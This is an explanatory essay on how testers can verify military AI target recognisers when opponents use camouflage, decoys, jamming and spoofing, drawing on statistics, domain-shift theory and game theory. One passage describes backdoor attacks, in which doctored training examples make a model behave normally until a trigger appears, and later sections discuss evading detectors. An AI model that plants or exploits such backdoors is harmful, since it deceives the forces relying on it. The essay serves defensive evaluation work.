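# Can Military AI Be Verified When the Enemy Deceives or Blinds Its Sensors?

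## What it means to test a military AI system against an opponent who deceives

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in pictures, sort radar and radio signals, steer drones and draft plans for headquarters. Before such a system enters service, testers collect data on how it behaves under stated conditions and judge those data against stated criteria, a process called test and evaluation. The results should predict how the system will perform in war. Often the prediction is fairly safe. An engine that starts in a cold chamber at minus thirty will very probably start on a cold morning, because no opponent controls the weather. The prediction is less reliable for a system that depends on sensors, because the enemy controls part of what those sensors pick up. Enemy crews can hide their vehicles, build dummies and transmit false signals, and they gain whenever conditions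 in war differ from those in the test.

### Training and scoring a recogniser

A hypothetical drone has a camera and a program that uses standard methods to mark enemy trucks in the pictures. In the acceptance test, the last check before the buyer takes delivery, the program finds 95% of the trucks.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. Nobody writes a rule for what a truck looks like, and the trained algorithm is a long list of numbers that no one can read as a description of one. Testers therefore mostly judge a recogniser by showing it pictures and counting its mistakes.

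They need fresh pictures for this. A model can fit its training pictures so closely that it fails on new ones, a fault that engineers call overfitting. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore has developers keep three sets apart. They train the model on the first, adjust its settings on the second, and measure it on the third, the test data, which must be independent of the training data. (The second set goes by the name "validation data", which is unfortunate, because it has little to do with validation as engineers otherwise use the word.)

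Suppose the truck detector's test set holds 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show one truck each and 9,000 show none. The detector marks a truck in 950 of the 1,000, a detection rate (or recall) of 95%. It also marks a truck in 180 of the 9,000 empty pictures, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Neither rate means much alone, since a program that marked a truck in every picture would have a perfect detection rate. The detector gives each picture a score and marks a truck when the score reaches a set threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector finds more trucks but raises more false alarms. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate together make one point on it.

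A buyer who knows both rates can still misread them, because the share of marks that are real trucks also depends on how common trucks are. In the test, 950 of the 1,130 marks were real trucks, about 84%. If the drone then flies over quiet country where one picture in a thousand contains a truck, 100,000 pictures will include 100 trucks. The same detector, with the same two rates, will find 95 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Fewer than one mark in twenty will be a truck, even though no enemy has interfered.

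### Meeting the specification and failing in the field

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification. Validation means showing that it is fit for its intended use in the real world. The Department of Defense glossary defines the terms similarly, tying verification to a specification requirement and validation to the operational need, which testers should assess in the most realistic environment they can achieve.

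Suppose a contract requires a truck detector to achieve a detection rate of at least 95% and a false-alarm rate of at most 2% on an agreed set of pictures. The detector meets both requirements, so the testers have verified it. At the front, where crews park under nets, it finds only one truck in three. The testers did their work correctly, but the specification didn't mention nets. When people ask whether anyone can "verify" a military AI system, they usually have this kind of failure in the field in mind. Strictly speaking, whether a system works in its intended use is a question of validation.

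The US Air Force has traditionally divided its testing into two stages, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and the terms of the contract. Operational testing then has representative users operate it under conditions as close as possible to those they expect in combat, and measures whether they can accomplish the mission. The National Academies committee thought this clean division had worked well for most weapons over seventy years but fails for AI. The committee called it certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

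*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles that people conflate in everyday speech. Testing generates data, evaluation applies judgment to the data, and the decision to field a system is based on that judgment along with operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may reasonably field a system with poor test results because the alternative is worse, but that choice doesn't improve the results.

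### Three questions about validity

Test validity is how far a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A test can fall short on any of three kinds of validity, which researchers call construct, internal and external. All three can be applied to the truck detector in plain terms.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the right thing. The acceptance test counted pictures, but a commander cares about how many trucks the system finds. If the pictures come from video, one truck on an open road may supply two hundred easy successes while a truck under trees supplies three failures. The system would then score almost 99% despite missing half the trucks.

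A test result is internally valid if it is sound for the conditions the testers used. If neighbouring frames of the same video went into both the training set and the test set, the detector was tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on, which undermines its score. Wrong labels or a handful of trucks photographed over and over would also make the score unreliable. Good practice can mostly prevent these problems.

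External validity is the extent to which a test result carries over to combat. It depends on representativeness, meaning how closely the test data and conditions match those the system will meet in use. A score can fully meet the first two criteria and still have no external validity.

Real projects do report risks to all three kinds of validity. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which presents a synthetic benchmark for military planning software, lists one for each. Its scoring might reward plans that would not survive expert review, its 50 templated cases cannot represent the complexity of operational planning, and it evaluates plans as isolated products although the motivation was a full planning process. The paper lists the scoring risk under internal validity, where others would surely put it under construct validity, but the classification matters less than checking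 all three.

An opponent mostly damages a test's external validity, meaning how well its results carry over to the field, but can also corrupt the data used to train the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that adversaries can do this through camouflage and concealment while a force is gathering the data. It also describes backdoor attacks, in which someone adds doctored examples to the training set so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. A test without the trigger accurately measures the model's behaviour in the trigger's absence, but does not reveal the backdoor. The committee considered testing for every possible trigger intractable.

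Richard and colleagues offer a useful checklist for external validity. Testers collect evidence from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points, with particular measures. That evidence supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches real operations. Richard and colleagues set aside simple image classifiers and study AI agents that assist command posts, keep memories and choose their own tools, but their checklist also applies to the truck detector.

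### Denial, deception and the confident wrong answer

Opponents interfere with sensors in two basic ways. Denial prevents a sensor from getting usable information. Deception gives it false information.

Smoke across a road denies a camera its view. Deception can be as cheap as painting a decoy. According to RFE/RL, Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure incoming missiles onto empty concrete. A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. A jammer denies it those echoes by flooding the receiver with noise, while a metal reflector in an empty field deceives it by returning an echo as strong as a vehicle's. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so jamming can drown them out, and spoofing replaces them with counterfeits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *GPS Interference* briefing explains that spoofing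 works because the signal carries no authentication or encryption and most devices accept whatever they receive.

Smoke and nets lower the detection rate, while decoys raise false alarms without changing it. A tester who reports only the share of real trucks found could therefore record a perfect result on a field full of plywood dummies. According to FAA guidance reposted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, the effects of spoofing may begin after a delay and persist after the spoofing ends. A trial that stops recording when the transmitter is switched off will miss any later effects.

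The Nautical Institute's *GNSS Denial* includes a sailors' saying that "jamming causes receivers to die, and spoofing causes them to lie". This is a good rule of thumb, but a trial off the English coast showed that it is not quite true.

In April 2008 the lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland, working with a British defence laboratory, put a jammer of about 1.5 watts on Flamborough Head and sailed the ship *Pole Star* back and forth through its beam. *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009) reports that two ordinary marine receivers produced false positions and flagged them as valid as the ship entered and left the beam, even though the jammer was not designed to counterfeit a position. One fix placed the ship on land, 22 kilometres west of its true position. Many of the false positions implied speeds above 100 knots, and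 the highest exceeded 5,000. A third, more expensive receiver, of the type surveyors use, gave no position while the interference lasted, which Grant and colleagues called the preferred outcome.

The same team explained this in Port Technology International (2019). When the jamming is much weaker than the satellite signal, the receiver works normally. When it is much stronger, the receiver gives no position. When the two are about equal, the receiver computes wrong positions from a mixture of both. Some of the errors were so absurd that any navigator would have rejected them, but others were close to the true position and came with believable speeds. Stronger interference was therefore safer in one respect, and a test with the jammer at full power and the ship well inside the beam would have recorded only the harmless failure, in which the receiver gives no position.

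These findings do not automatically apply to other equipment. During a second set of demonstrations in 2009, the position transponder on another ship, the *Galatea*, stopped transmitting and sent out no false data. But ESA's *Testing satnav spoofing in North Sea* (2020) describes trials with the same ship in which satellite navigation gave hazardously misleading information and raised no alarm, so one device failing safely does not show that the rest of the bridge equipment will. The 2008 trial was also limited, as the team pointed out, because the *Pole Star*'s crew knew the jamming was coming and had set up the radar to steer by. A crew without warning would have done worse, and the trial can't show by how much.

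Image recognisers have the same weakness. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Its first data came from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence score was 90%. Simpson did not say how many images were used, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of targets all changed at once, we can't tell which change caused the errors. The episode does show that a confidence score can stay high while accuracy collapses. The National Academies committee wrote that AI models in general cannot robustly detect data unlike their training data.

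Operators can be told to trust the truck detector when its score is high and check by eye when it's low, but this safeguard works only if the score drops when something is wrong. A jammed receiver that still sets its "valid" flag, or a recogniser that scores a wrong answer at 90%, gives the operator no cue to check.

### Why test data stop resembling use

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train and test it. This happened in the Air Force program with no enemy involved. The cause of the shift matters as much as its size to anyone relying on a test.

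Natural change is the mildest cause of lost accuracy. Snow falls, lenses get dirty, landscapes change, and the National Academies committee noted that even a routine update to a sensor's software can shift the data. The losses can still be large. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, repeated by Air Force Times, the targeting platform Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the figures illustrate how much conditions can matter. Testers can sample natural change by photographing trucks in snow, rain and dust in roughly the proportions they expect. Their average result is a fair forecast of accuracy in the field, because the weather doesn't depend on the detector's weaknesses.

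An opponent's countermeasure can be deliberate but fixed. Suppose an army has issued the same camouflage net for twenty years and will keep issuing it whatever the drones do. Because the net was designed to hide trucks, it will lower the detection rate more than a random change of scenery would. But testers can drape one over a truck, measure the new detection rate and use that figure for as long as the net remains in service. It would also be easy to measure the effect of the tyres that appeared on the wings of valuable Russian aircraft in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a remark quoted by RFE/RL that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top.

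An adaptive opponent observes the system, or its tests, and changes behaviour in response. The physical means may be the same, such as a net or a pot of paint, but the opponent now chooses them based on the detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, described the cycle to RFE/RL when discussing the stripes that Russian crews have begun to paint on their trucks. The drone's makers must retrain the classifier on thousands of images of the new paint, and the crews can then change the paint again. Against such an opponent, a detection rate measured on today's paint is accurate but soon goes out of date. A detector that performs well may even hasten the change, since destroying plain green trucks gives crews a strong reason to stop driving them.

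Testing can still be useful against an opponent who adapts, because adaptation has limits. The crews rarely learn why a particular drone missed, paint and labour cost money, and a disguised truck still has to be able to drive. These limits constrain some opponents more than others, so testers have to record which opponent they are assuming.

### Naming the opponent

A threat model is a written list of what testers assume the opponent knows, can do and can afford. It goes further than a description of the system's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter the system, affect it or extract data from it. If the attack surface includes a camera's view of the road, for example, the threat model must also include an assumption about whether people on that road have a paint sprayer.

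For the truck detector, testers might assume that the opponent knows drones use cameras and recognition software but has no copy of the program. They might also assume that it can use nets, paint and wooden dummies but has no access to the training pictures, and that it can afford a day's work on each truck but not a new fleet. Finally, they might assume that its crews see which trucks the drones hit and get new instructions within a month. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and each affects how far a test result can be trusted. For example, if the opponent captures a drone and copies the program, its crews can try a hundred paint schemes against the copy in private and bring only the best one to the front.

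United States rules already call for tests under realistic conditions that include potential adversary action, but they leave testers to decide which actions to include. According to the Department of Defense, one limitation of adversarial testing is that its assumptions about the adversary may not fully represent real threats. Writing those assumptions down in a threat model lets an intelligence officer dispute them, although it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

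Naming the opponent helps turn a loose claim, such as "the detector finds 95% of trucks", into one that evidence could support or refute. A testable version might be that in daylight, with this camera, at ranges under two kilometres, and against crews who use nets and paint but have not studied this version, the detector finds at least 80% of trucks with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. The claim should also state that it expires when crews change their paint or after six months, whichever comes first. Richard and colleagues propose defined expiry conditions for evidence about AI agents, partly because an agent that accumulates memory is no longer quite the system the testers examined. Evidence about the truck detector will age even if its program stays the same, because the trucks change. Evaluators should therefore ask which claims about the system any test, proof, exercise or combat record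 can support, against which opponent, and for how long.

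## What statistics says about a test score when the opponent chooses the conditions

Suppose testers run the truck detector through 300 trials, each with one truck in view, and it finds the truck every time. It could still miss trucks in later trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons who claim series of operations without a death, recommends the rule of thumb that after n trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 trials, that upper limit is about 1%.

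If the detector misses with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For n = 300, the exact limit is 0.99%. The shortcut of dividing 3 by n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. "95% confidence" means only that a detector that missed 1% of trucks would still get through 300 trials without a miss about one time in twenty.

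By similar arithmetic, the detector's actual score of 950 trucks found out of 1,000 has a sampling error of only about 1.5 percentage points either way. But these calculations use no information about trucks or war. To forecast the detector's performance from its score, a tester also has to assume that the trials were independent, that the labels were correct, and that the trials were drawn at random from the conditions of use.

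Testers can mostly control whether their trials are independent. If the 300 trials were 30 trucks photographed ten times each, and the system tends to get all ten pictures of a truck right or all ten wrong, then n is closer to 30 than to 300 and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

Labels are easy to get right on a test range because the testers parked the trucks themselves. In war footage, an analyst has to decide what each picture shows, and a good dummy can deceive both the analyst and the detector. If 20 of the 300 "trucks" were plywood, the perfect record includes 20 false alarms scored as successes.

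An opponent who chooses the conditions breaks the assumption of a random draw. Testers can sample next winter's weather from past winters, but they can't sample paint that the crews haven't chosen yet. More trials don't solve this. Three million trials without a miss on plain green trucks would put the miss rate for those trucks below one in a million, but they wouldn't show how often the system misses striped ones.

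### Who sets the mixture

Suppose the detector finds 95% of ordinary trucks but only 40% of repainted ones. If the crews have repainted a share s of their trucks, the overall detection rate is

0.95(1 − s) + 0.40s = 0.95 − 0.55s.

The rate is 89.5% with a tenth of the trucks repainted, 67.5% with half repainted, and 40% with all of them repainted. This example has no sampling error and the detector never changes, so the whole drop comes from the change in s, which the opponent sets.

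Every test set has some value of s built into it, even if nobody chose that value. For a set with no repainted trucks, s = 0. The usual advice on test data is to cover a wide range of targets, sensors and backgrounds, include each about as often as it is likely to occur, collect enough pictures that chance matters little, and revise the mix when expectations about the threat change. This is good advice and may be nearly sufficient for snow and dust, but the opponent decides whether to repaint trucks, so testers have to guess how often repainted trucks will occur.

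Testers would do better to report the two rates separately and not assume a value for s. If the commander needs a detection rate of at least 80%, then by the formula the detector is good enough as long as the crews have repainted fewer than about 27% of their trucks. Intelligence officers can monitor that share, although their count will be about a month out of date.

The 40% is also uncertain, because repainted trucks are scarce on test ranges. If testers had only 50 and the detector found 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 54%, and as s approaches 1 the overall forecast becomes just as uncertain. The opponent may also have several paint schemes to choose from. Suppose the detector finds 40%, 60% and 80% of the trucks painted in three different schemes. The average is 60%, but crews who discover which scheme works best will all use it, and the detector will then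 find only 40%. This is why game theorists judge a system by how it performs against the opponent's best response rather than by its average.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

Testers would like a theorem that limits how much accuracy a detector can lose when conditions change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one. They call the original conditions the source and the new conditions the target. For a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers, they showed that, with a probability the user can choose,

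target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ.

The source error is the share of wrong answers under the original conditions. The acceptance test estimates it.

The divergence measures how different the two sets of pictures look to classifiers of the type in use. Any two such classifiers disagree with each other on some fraction of the source pictures and some fraction of the target pictures. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair can produce. Measuring it doesn't require knowing which pictures contain trucks, because it only compares the classifiers' answers with each other. In practice engineers approximate this kind of measure by training a program to tell source pictures from target pictures. If the best program does no better than chance, the divergence is close to zero. If it can separate them perfectly, half the divergence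 equals 1, and the bound doesn't rule out a detector that is wrong every time.

The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a limited number of pictures. Its formula is 4√[(2d log 2m′ + log(2/δ))/m′], where m′ is the number of unlabelled pictures from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The term shrinks slowly as the number of pictures grows. For d = 1,000, which is tiny by the standards of modern neural networks, and 10,000 pictures from each side, it comes to about 5.6, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Engineers therefore can't use the theorem to certify a detector, but they can use it to identify which quantities have to be small.

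Lastly, λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family could achieve. It is small if one classifier could recognise both green trucks and striped trucks. If the new nets make trucks look exactly like bushes, no classifier can do well on the target pictures, so λ is large however good the test score was.

Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to a new user. They can reasonably hope for a small λ because people generally agree about what is spam. But truck crews try to make both the divergence and λ as large as they can.

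Testers can't estimate either quantity for a countermeasure nobody has seen. Estimating the divergence requires pictures from the target conditions, and none exist until the crews have painted their trucks. Testers can paint some trucks themselves, but then they learn the divergence for their own paint. Once drones have photographed the crews' trucks, testers can make the comparison, until the next repainting. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, recommend that independent assessors compare the training and evaluation data with samples from the place of use, but they admit that it is difficult to predict how an environment may change.

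### Why new pictures without labels are not enough

Even a large supply of new pictures leaves λ unknown, because λ depends on which of them really show trucks. Suppose a drone returns with 10,000 pictures and the detector marks 500 of them. All 500 may show trucks, or the crews may have put dummies in those 500 places and hidden the trucks under nets elsewhere, so that the pictures look the same. Any calculation that uses only the pictures must give the same answer in both cases, even though the marks are all right in the first and all wrong in the second.

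*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this in general form. Suppose a tester knows everything about the source data, including its labels, and everything about the target pictures except their labels. If the classifier is unrestricted, the tester can work out its accuracy on the target pictures only if assumptions about the shift leave only one possible way to label them.

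Two common assumptions each make it possible to estimate a system's error under new conditions. Under "covariate shift", some kinds of picture become more or less common, but a picture that looks a given way is as likely to show a truck as it was before, and no entirely new kinds of picture appear. Under "label shift", trucks become more or less common but look the same as before. These assumptions are often sensible when the changes are natural, but an opponent can break either one. A convincing dummy breaks the first because a picture that looks like a truck becomes less likely to show one, and painting the trucks breaks the second because it changes how they look. Choosing the wrong assumption can also produce a wrong estimate. Garg and colleagues give an example in which a method that correctly estimates the error under one assumption gets it wrong under the other, from the same data.

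Later work has not found a way around this. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) assumes that some feature of the data continues to predict the label, but still finds cases where no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can reveal which feature it is. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that extra unlabelled inputs describe the inputs more exactly but give no information about the labels. Guarantees are possible again if one assumes a limit on how far the joint distribution of inputs and labels can move, but against an opponent this means making an assumption about what the opponent is able and willing to do.

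Estimates of accuracy made without labels can still be useful when the shift is mild. Garg and colleagues use labelled source data to set a threshold on the classifier's confidence, so that the share of pictures scoring above it equals the known accuracy. The share of new pictures above that threshold is then the predicted accuracy. On image and text benchmarks with blurred pictures, re-collected datasets and unfamiliar subgroups, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They point out that every such method, including theirs, must fail on some kinds of shift.

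An estimate based on confidence can be far off even without an enemy. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reported that a US Air Force target recogniser did well when all the conditions were perfect. Its accuracy was later 25% while its confidence was 90%, so anyone who used its confidence to predict its accuracy would have been wrong by 65 points. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, armed forces often have plenty of one type of imagery, such as overhead views, but very little of any other, and pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Some developers fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones. A tester must then also assume that the artificial images resemble conditions in the field.

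### Trials that produce no usable image

In the cases so far, every trial has produced a picture. An opponent can prevent that with smoke or jamming, and then some of the test data is missing because the opponent chose to block it.

Suppose 70% of trials give usable images and the detector is right on 95% of those. If its accuracy on the other 30% is a, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.70 + a × 0.30. Without further assumptions, a could be anything from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. The economist Manski (2026) explains bounds of this kind in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The width of the range, here 30 points, equals the share of trials without usable images. Running ten times as many trials won't narrow it, because the same share of the new trials will lack usable images.

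Sometimes the question determines a. Suppose every trial contained a truck and the commander asks what share of them the drone found. A drone that saw only smoke found nothing, so a = 0 and the answer is 66.5%. The full range matters when the detector gave answers that nobody could check, perhaps because jamming cut the link that carried the recordings, or when the buyer wants to know how the detector would have done with a clear view.

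Dropping the unusable trials and reporting 95% is legitimate if the data are "missing at random", meaning that whether a trial went missing had nothing to do with how it would have turned out. Manski thinks this is rarely credible even in ordinary social research, and it is much less credible when crews light smoke pots because they have something to hide. The 95% is then an exact score for the usable trials only, and Manski criticises the habit of giving up relevance for certainty in this way.

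Testers can narrow the range with assumptions weaker than randomness. If they accept that the detector does no better in smoke than in clear air, the top of the range falls from 96.5% to 95%. If separate trials with known targets show that it gets at least half of the smoky cases right, the bottom rises from 66.5% to 81.5%. Testers can also combine trials. If 90% of the images in a second week were usable and the detector was right on 80% of them, its overall accuracy that week was between 72% and 82%. If the true accuracy was the same in both weeks, it must lie in both weeks' ranges, and the second week's falls wholly inside the first week's original range of 66.5% to 96.5%. But combining the weeks assumes that nothing important changed between them, so it would be a mistake against crews who repaint between trials.

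The opponent also decides how much of the data is missing. If half the trials are unusable and the detector is right on 95% of the rest, its accuracy across all trials could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%.

### Measuring resistance by effort

Engineers who estimate reliability rely on the same premises as the truck testers, mostly without trouble. Deswarte and Kaâniche explain why in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*. The usual models treat faults as independent random events with known distributions. Deswarte and Kaâniche consider this assumption acceptable for physical hardware faults, roughly acceptable for most software bugs, and unacceptable for attacks.

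Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked how much of reliability theory could apply to security. Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a given time. They argued that time is a poor measure for security because a system that nobody attacks can go without a breach indefinitely. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which includes money, hours, skill and whatever the attacker learns by practising on other systems. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system withstands an effort of e.

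This also applies to the truck detector. Let e be the hours a crew spends disguising a truck, and let R(e) be the chance that the drone finds it anyway. R(e) might be 95% at zero hours, 80% after an hour with nets and 40% after a day with paint. Testers can measure how well the detector withstands a given effort. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left aside how much effort the enemy will make, partly because it is so hard to know. In the mixture calculation, the 40% is a property of the detector, while s depends on the enemy.

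The rest of reliability theory transfers less well. Its simplest models assume that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so success gets harder as those ideas run out, but they also learn as they go, which makes success easier. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might cancel out, which would make these models a fair approximation, but they had no data to support this. They were more confident that security never has a fixed "operational profile", the stable distribution of inputs that reliability engineers sample from. Attackers abandon what has failed and invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

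Failed attacks can also have value. Someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success still has information worth selling. Likewise, when a paint scheme fails, other crews learn not to use it.

Littlewood and colleagues defend the use of probability here. They argue that, to a system's owner, an unforeseen attack looks much like an unforeseen natural event, which engineers treat statistically. They favour subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. This seems right but limited. An intelligence officer may put the chance of a repainting within six months at 70%, and a commander can plan with that figure. But the figure comes from the officer's knowledge of the enemy, and 300 trials of the detector contribute nothing to it.

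They concluded that they were "presently far from having a modelling theory" that could attach such measures to particular systems, and suggested experiments with "tame" attackers. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, describe two such experiments, which they designed to study how one might measure effort and reward. Such experiments may be easier with trucks, since time spent painting is simpler to define than time spent hacking.

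### Do worst cases overstate the danger?

A calculation that allows the opponent to do anything may seem too pessimistic, because real armies run short of paint, labour and time. Statisticians have made the same complaint about their own methods. Manski recounts that in 1954 William Cochran helped to propose worst-case error figures for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977 considered them too large to be useful.

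The complaint has force, because the enemy's resources are limited. Suppose the enemy has 5,000 trucks, repainting one takes a day's work, and only 1,000 days of labour are available before the offensive. Then s can't exceed 0.2, and the detector will find at least 84% of the trucks, far more than 40%. In some operations s may be close to zero. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times, says autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives against targets without camouflage.

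But the budget limits only how many trucks the crews repaint, so they can choose which ones. If the 1,000 repainted trucks carry half of the army's ammunition, the drones will find 84% of the trucks but only 67.5% of the ammunition. Repainting also gets faster with practice. Finding a scheme that works may take weeks of trial and error, but crews can then copy it with a stencil. Littlewood and colleagues noted similarly that some computer weaknesses, once exploited, allow many further breaches with little effort. If practice cuts the time to repaint a truck from a day to a quarter of a day, the same labour covers 4,000 trucks, and detection falls to 51%.

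Physical limits constrain an opponent more reliably than budgets do. A truck has to carry a load along a road, and its engine gets hot whatever colour the truck is painted. Littlewood and colleagues left open whether a system's resistance to attack falls to zero as the attacker's effort grows or levels off above zero. For trucks, the physical limits give some reason to expect it to level off, though only trials can show where. When engineers can state the limit exactly, as a set of changes the opponent can make to the image, they can sometimes prove that none of those changes will fool the model. This is the idea behind certified robustness.

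Worst cases are not always exaggerated, either. The hypothetical paint brings the truck detector down to 40%, but the Air Force's program did worse than that when nobody was trying to deceive it. The objection is right that a forecast should not assume unlimited enemy effort, but anyone who sets a numerical limit needs evidence for it. That evidence has to be about the enemy's workshops, paint stocks and spare labour, which tests of the detector cannot measure.

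## Game theory: reasoning about an opponent who adapts to the tests

Engineers usually guard against random errors and mistakes. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts this with sending messages over a network that an enemy controls. Such a network can return answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong" just when they do the most harm.

In one of their cases, a large British bank stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the magnetic strip of their cash card. A thief with a card-writing machine found that he could change the account number on his own card to another customer's, type his own PIN and take that customer's money. The bank could have tested thousands of scratched and worn cards without finding this flaw, because damage almost never turns one valid account number into another.

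Anderson and Needham concede that it is "hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil". Testers can check for every known trick and still miss a new one. Game theory helps with the tricks that testers can list, though it doesn't remove this difficulty. Testers write down the choices open to each side, measure the result of each combination, and ask what an opponent who knew those results would do.

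### Two detectors and an opponent who replies

Suppose a force has two truck detectors, A and B, and each drone can carry only one of them. The enemy crews have two countermeasures, nets and paint, and can afford one per truck. Trials give these detection rates:

| Detector | Against nets | Against paint | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
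| A on a random quarter of flights, B on the rest | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

A tester who averages the results will prefer B, at 70%. But that average holds only if crews use nets half the time. Once they learn that the force has fielded B, they will all use paint, and B will find 60%. If the force fields A, they will all use nets, and A will find 30%. B is still better, but the buyer should expect it to find 60%.

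The force can do better by choosing a detector at random before each flight. If it uses A with probability p, it finds 0.30p + 0.80(1 − p) = 0.80 − 0.50p of the trucks under nets and 0.90p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.30p of the painted ones. The two rates are equal when p = 0.25, and both are then 67.5%. Even crews who know p and how well each detector works can't push the average below 67.5%. The force can't count on more than that, because crews can hold either detector to 67.5% by using nets on a random 37.5% of their trucks.

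Game theorists call this random choice a mixed strategy. The 67.5% holds only if the crews don't know which detector is overhead when they choose a countermeasure. If A and B fly on drones that look different, and crews can switch countermeasures in time, they will use nets against A and paint against B, and the mix will find only 52.5%. The 67.5% is also an average over many flights. On a night when the crews use nets and the draw picks A, the drone finds 30%, so a commander with one chance might prefer B.

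A drone could also run both detectors and mark a truck whenever either one did. It would then find at least 80% of trucks under nets and at least 90% of those under paint, but it could also raise more false alarms. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the pair could have a rate of up to 4%.

The guarantee's most serious limit is that it covers only the countermeasures in the table. If the crews start using smoke, and A finds 40% of trucks behind it while B finds 20%, the mix finds 25%.

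A test report should therefore give each detector's detection rate against each countermeasure, with the number of trials, and should show the worst rate more prominently than the average. It should also state which countermeasures the testers tried, which they considered but left out, and what they assumed the crews could see before choosing. Anderson and Needham similarly recommend that security designers be explicit about their goals and starting assumptions.

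### Classifiers that anticipate a reply

In the two-detector game, the detectors stay fixed. Researchers have also studied classifiers that designers build or retrain to account for the opponent's response, often in spam filtering, where data are plentiful.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game and lists camouflage against aerial surveillance as a similar arms race. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who makes the changes only if getting the message through is worth more. In the simplest experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before any tampering, and all 481 after the spammer added the words most typical of honest mail. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that calculated which original messages the spammer would have turned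 into the one received. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the new filter recovered only part of the loss, missing 164 spam messages where the standard filter missed 408.

The recovery depends on strong assumptions: both sides know each other's costs, nobody has tampered with the training data, and the spammer still believes the old filter is in place. The figure of 93 therefore measures how the new filter performs against an attack designed for the old one. Truck crews would eventually adapt to the new one. The spammer in this model also never alters legitimate messages, which correspond to pictures without trucks, so the model doesn't cover a dummy truck placed in an empty field.

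Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter play repeatedly, and in the scenario where the spammer added words, their strategies never stabilized. Words that helped spam through in one round looked suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then stopped treating them as suspicious. Truck crews could similarly go back to plain green once the drones had been retrained on stripes, so testers should keep pictures of old countermeasures in the test set.

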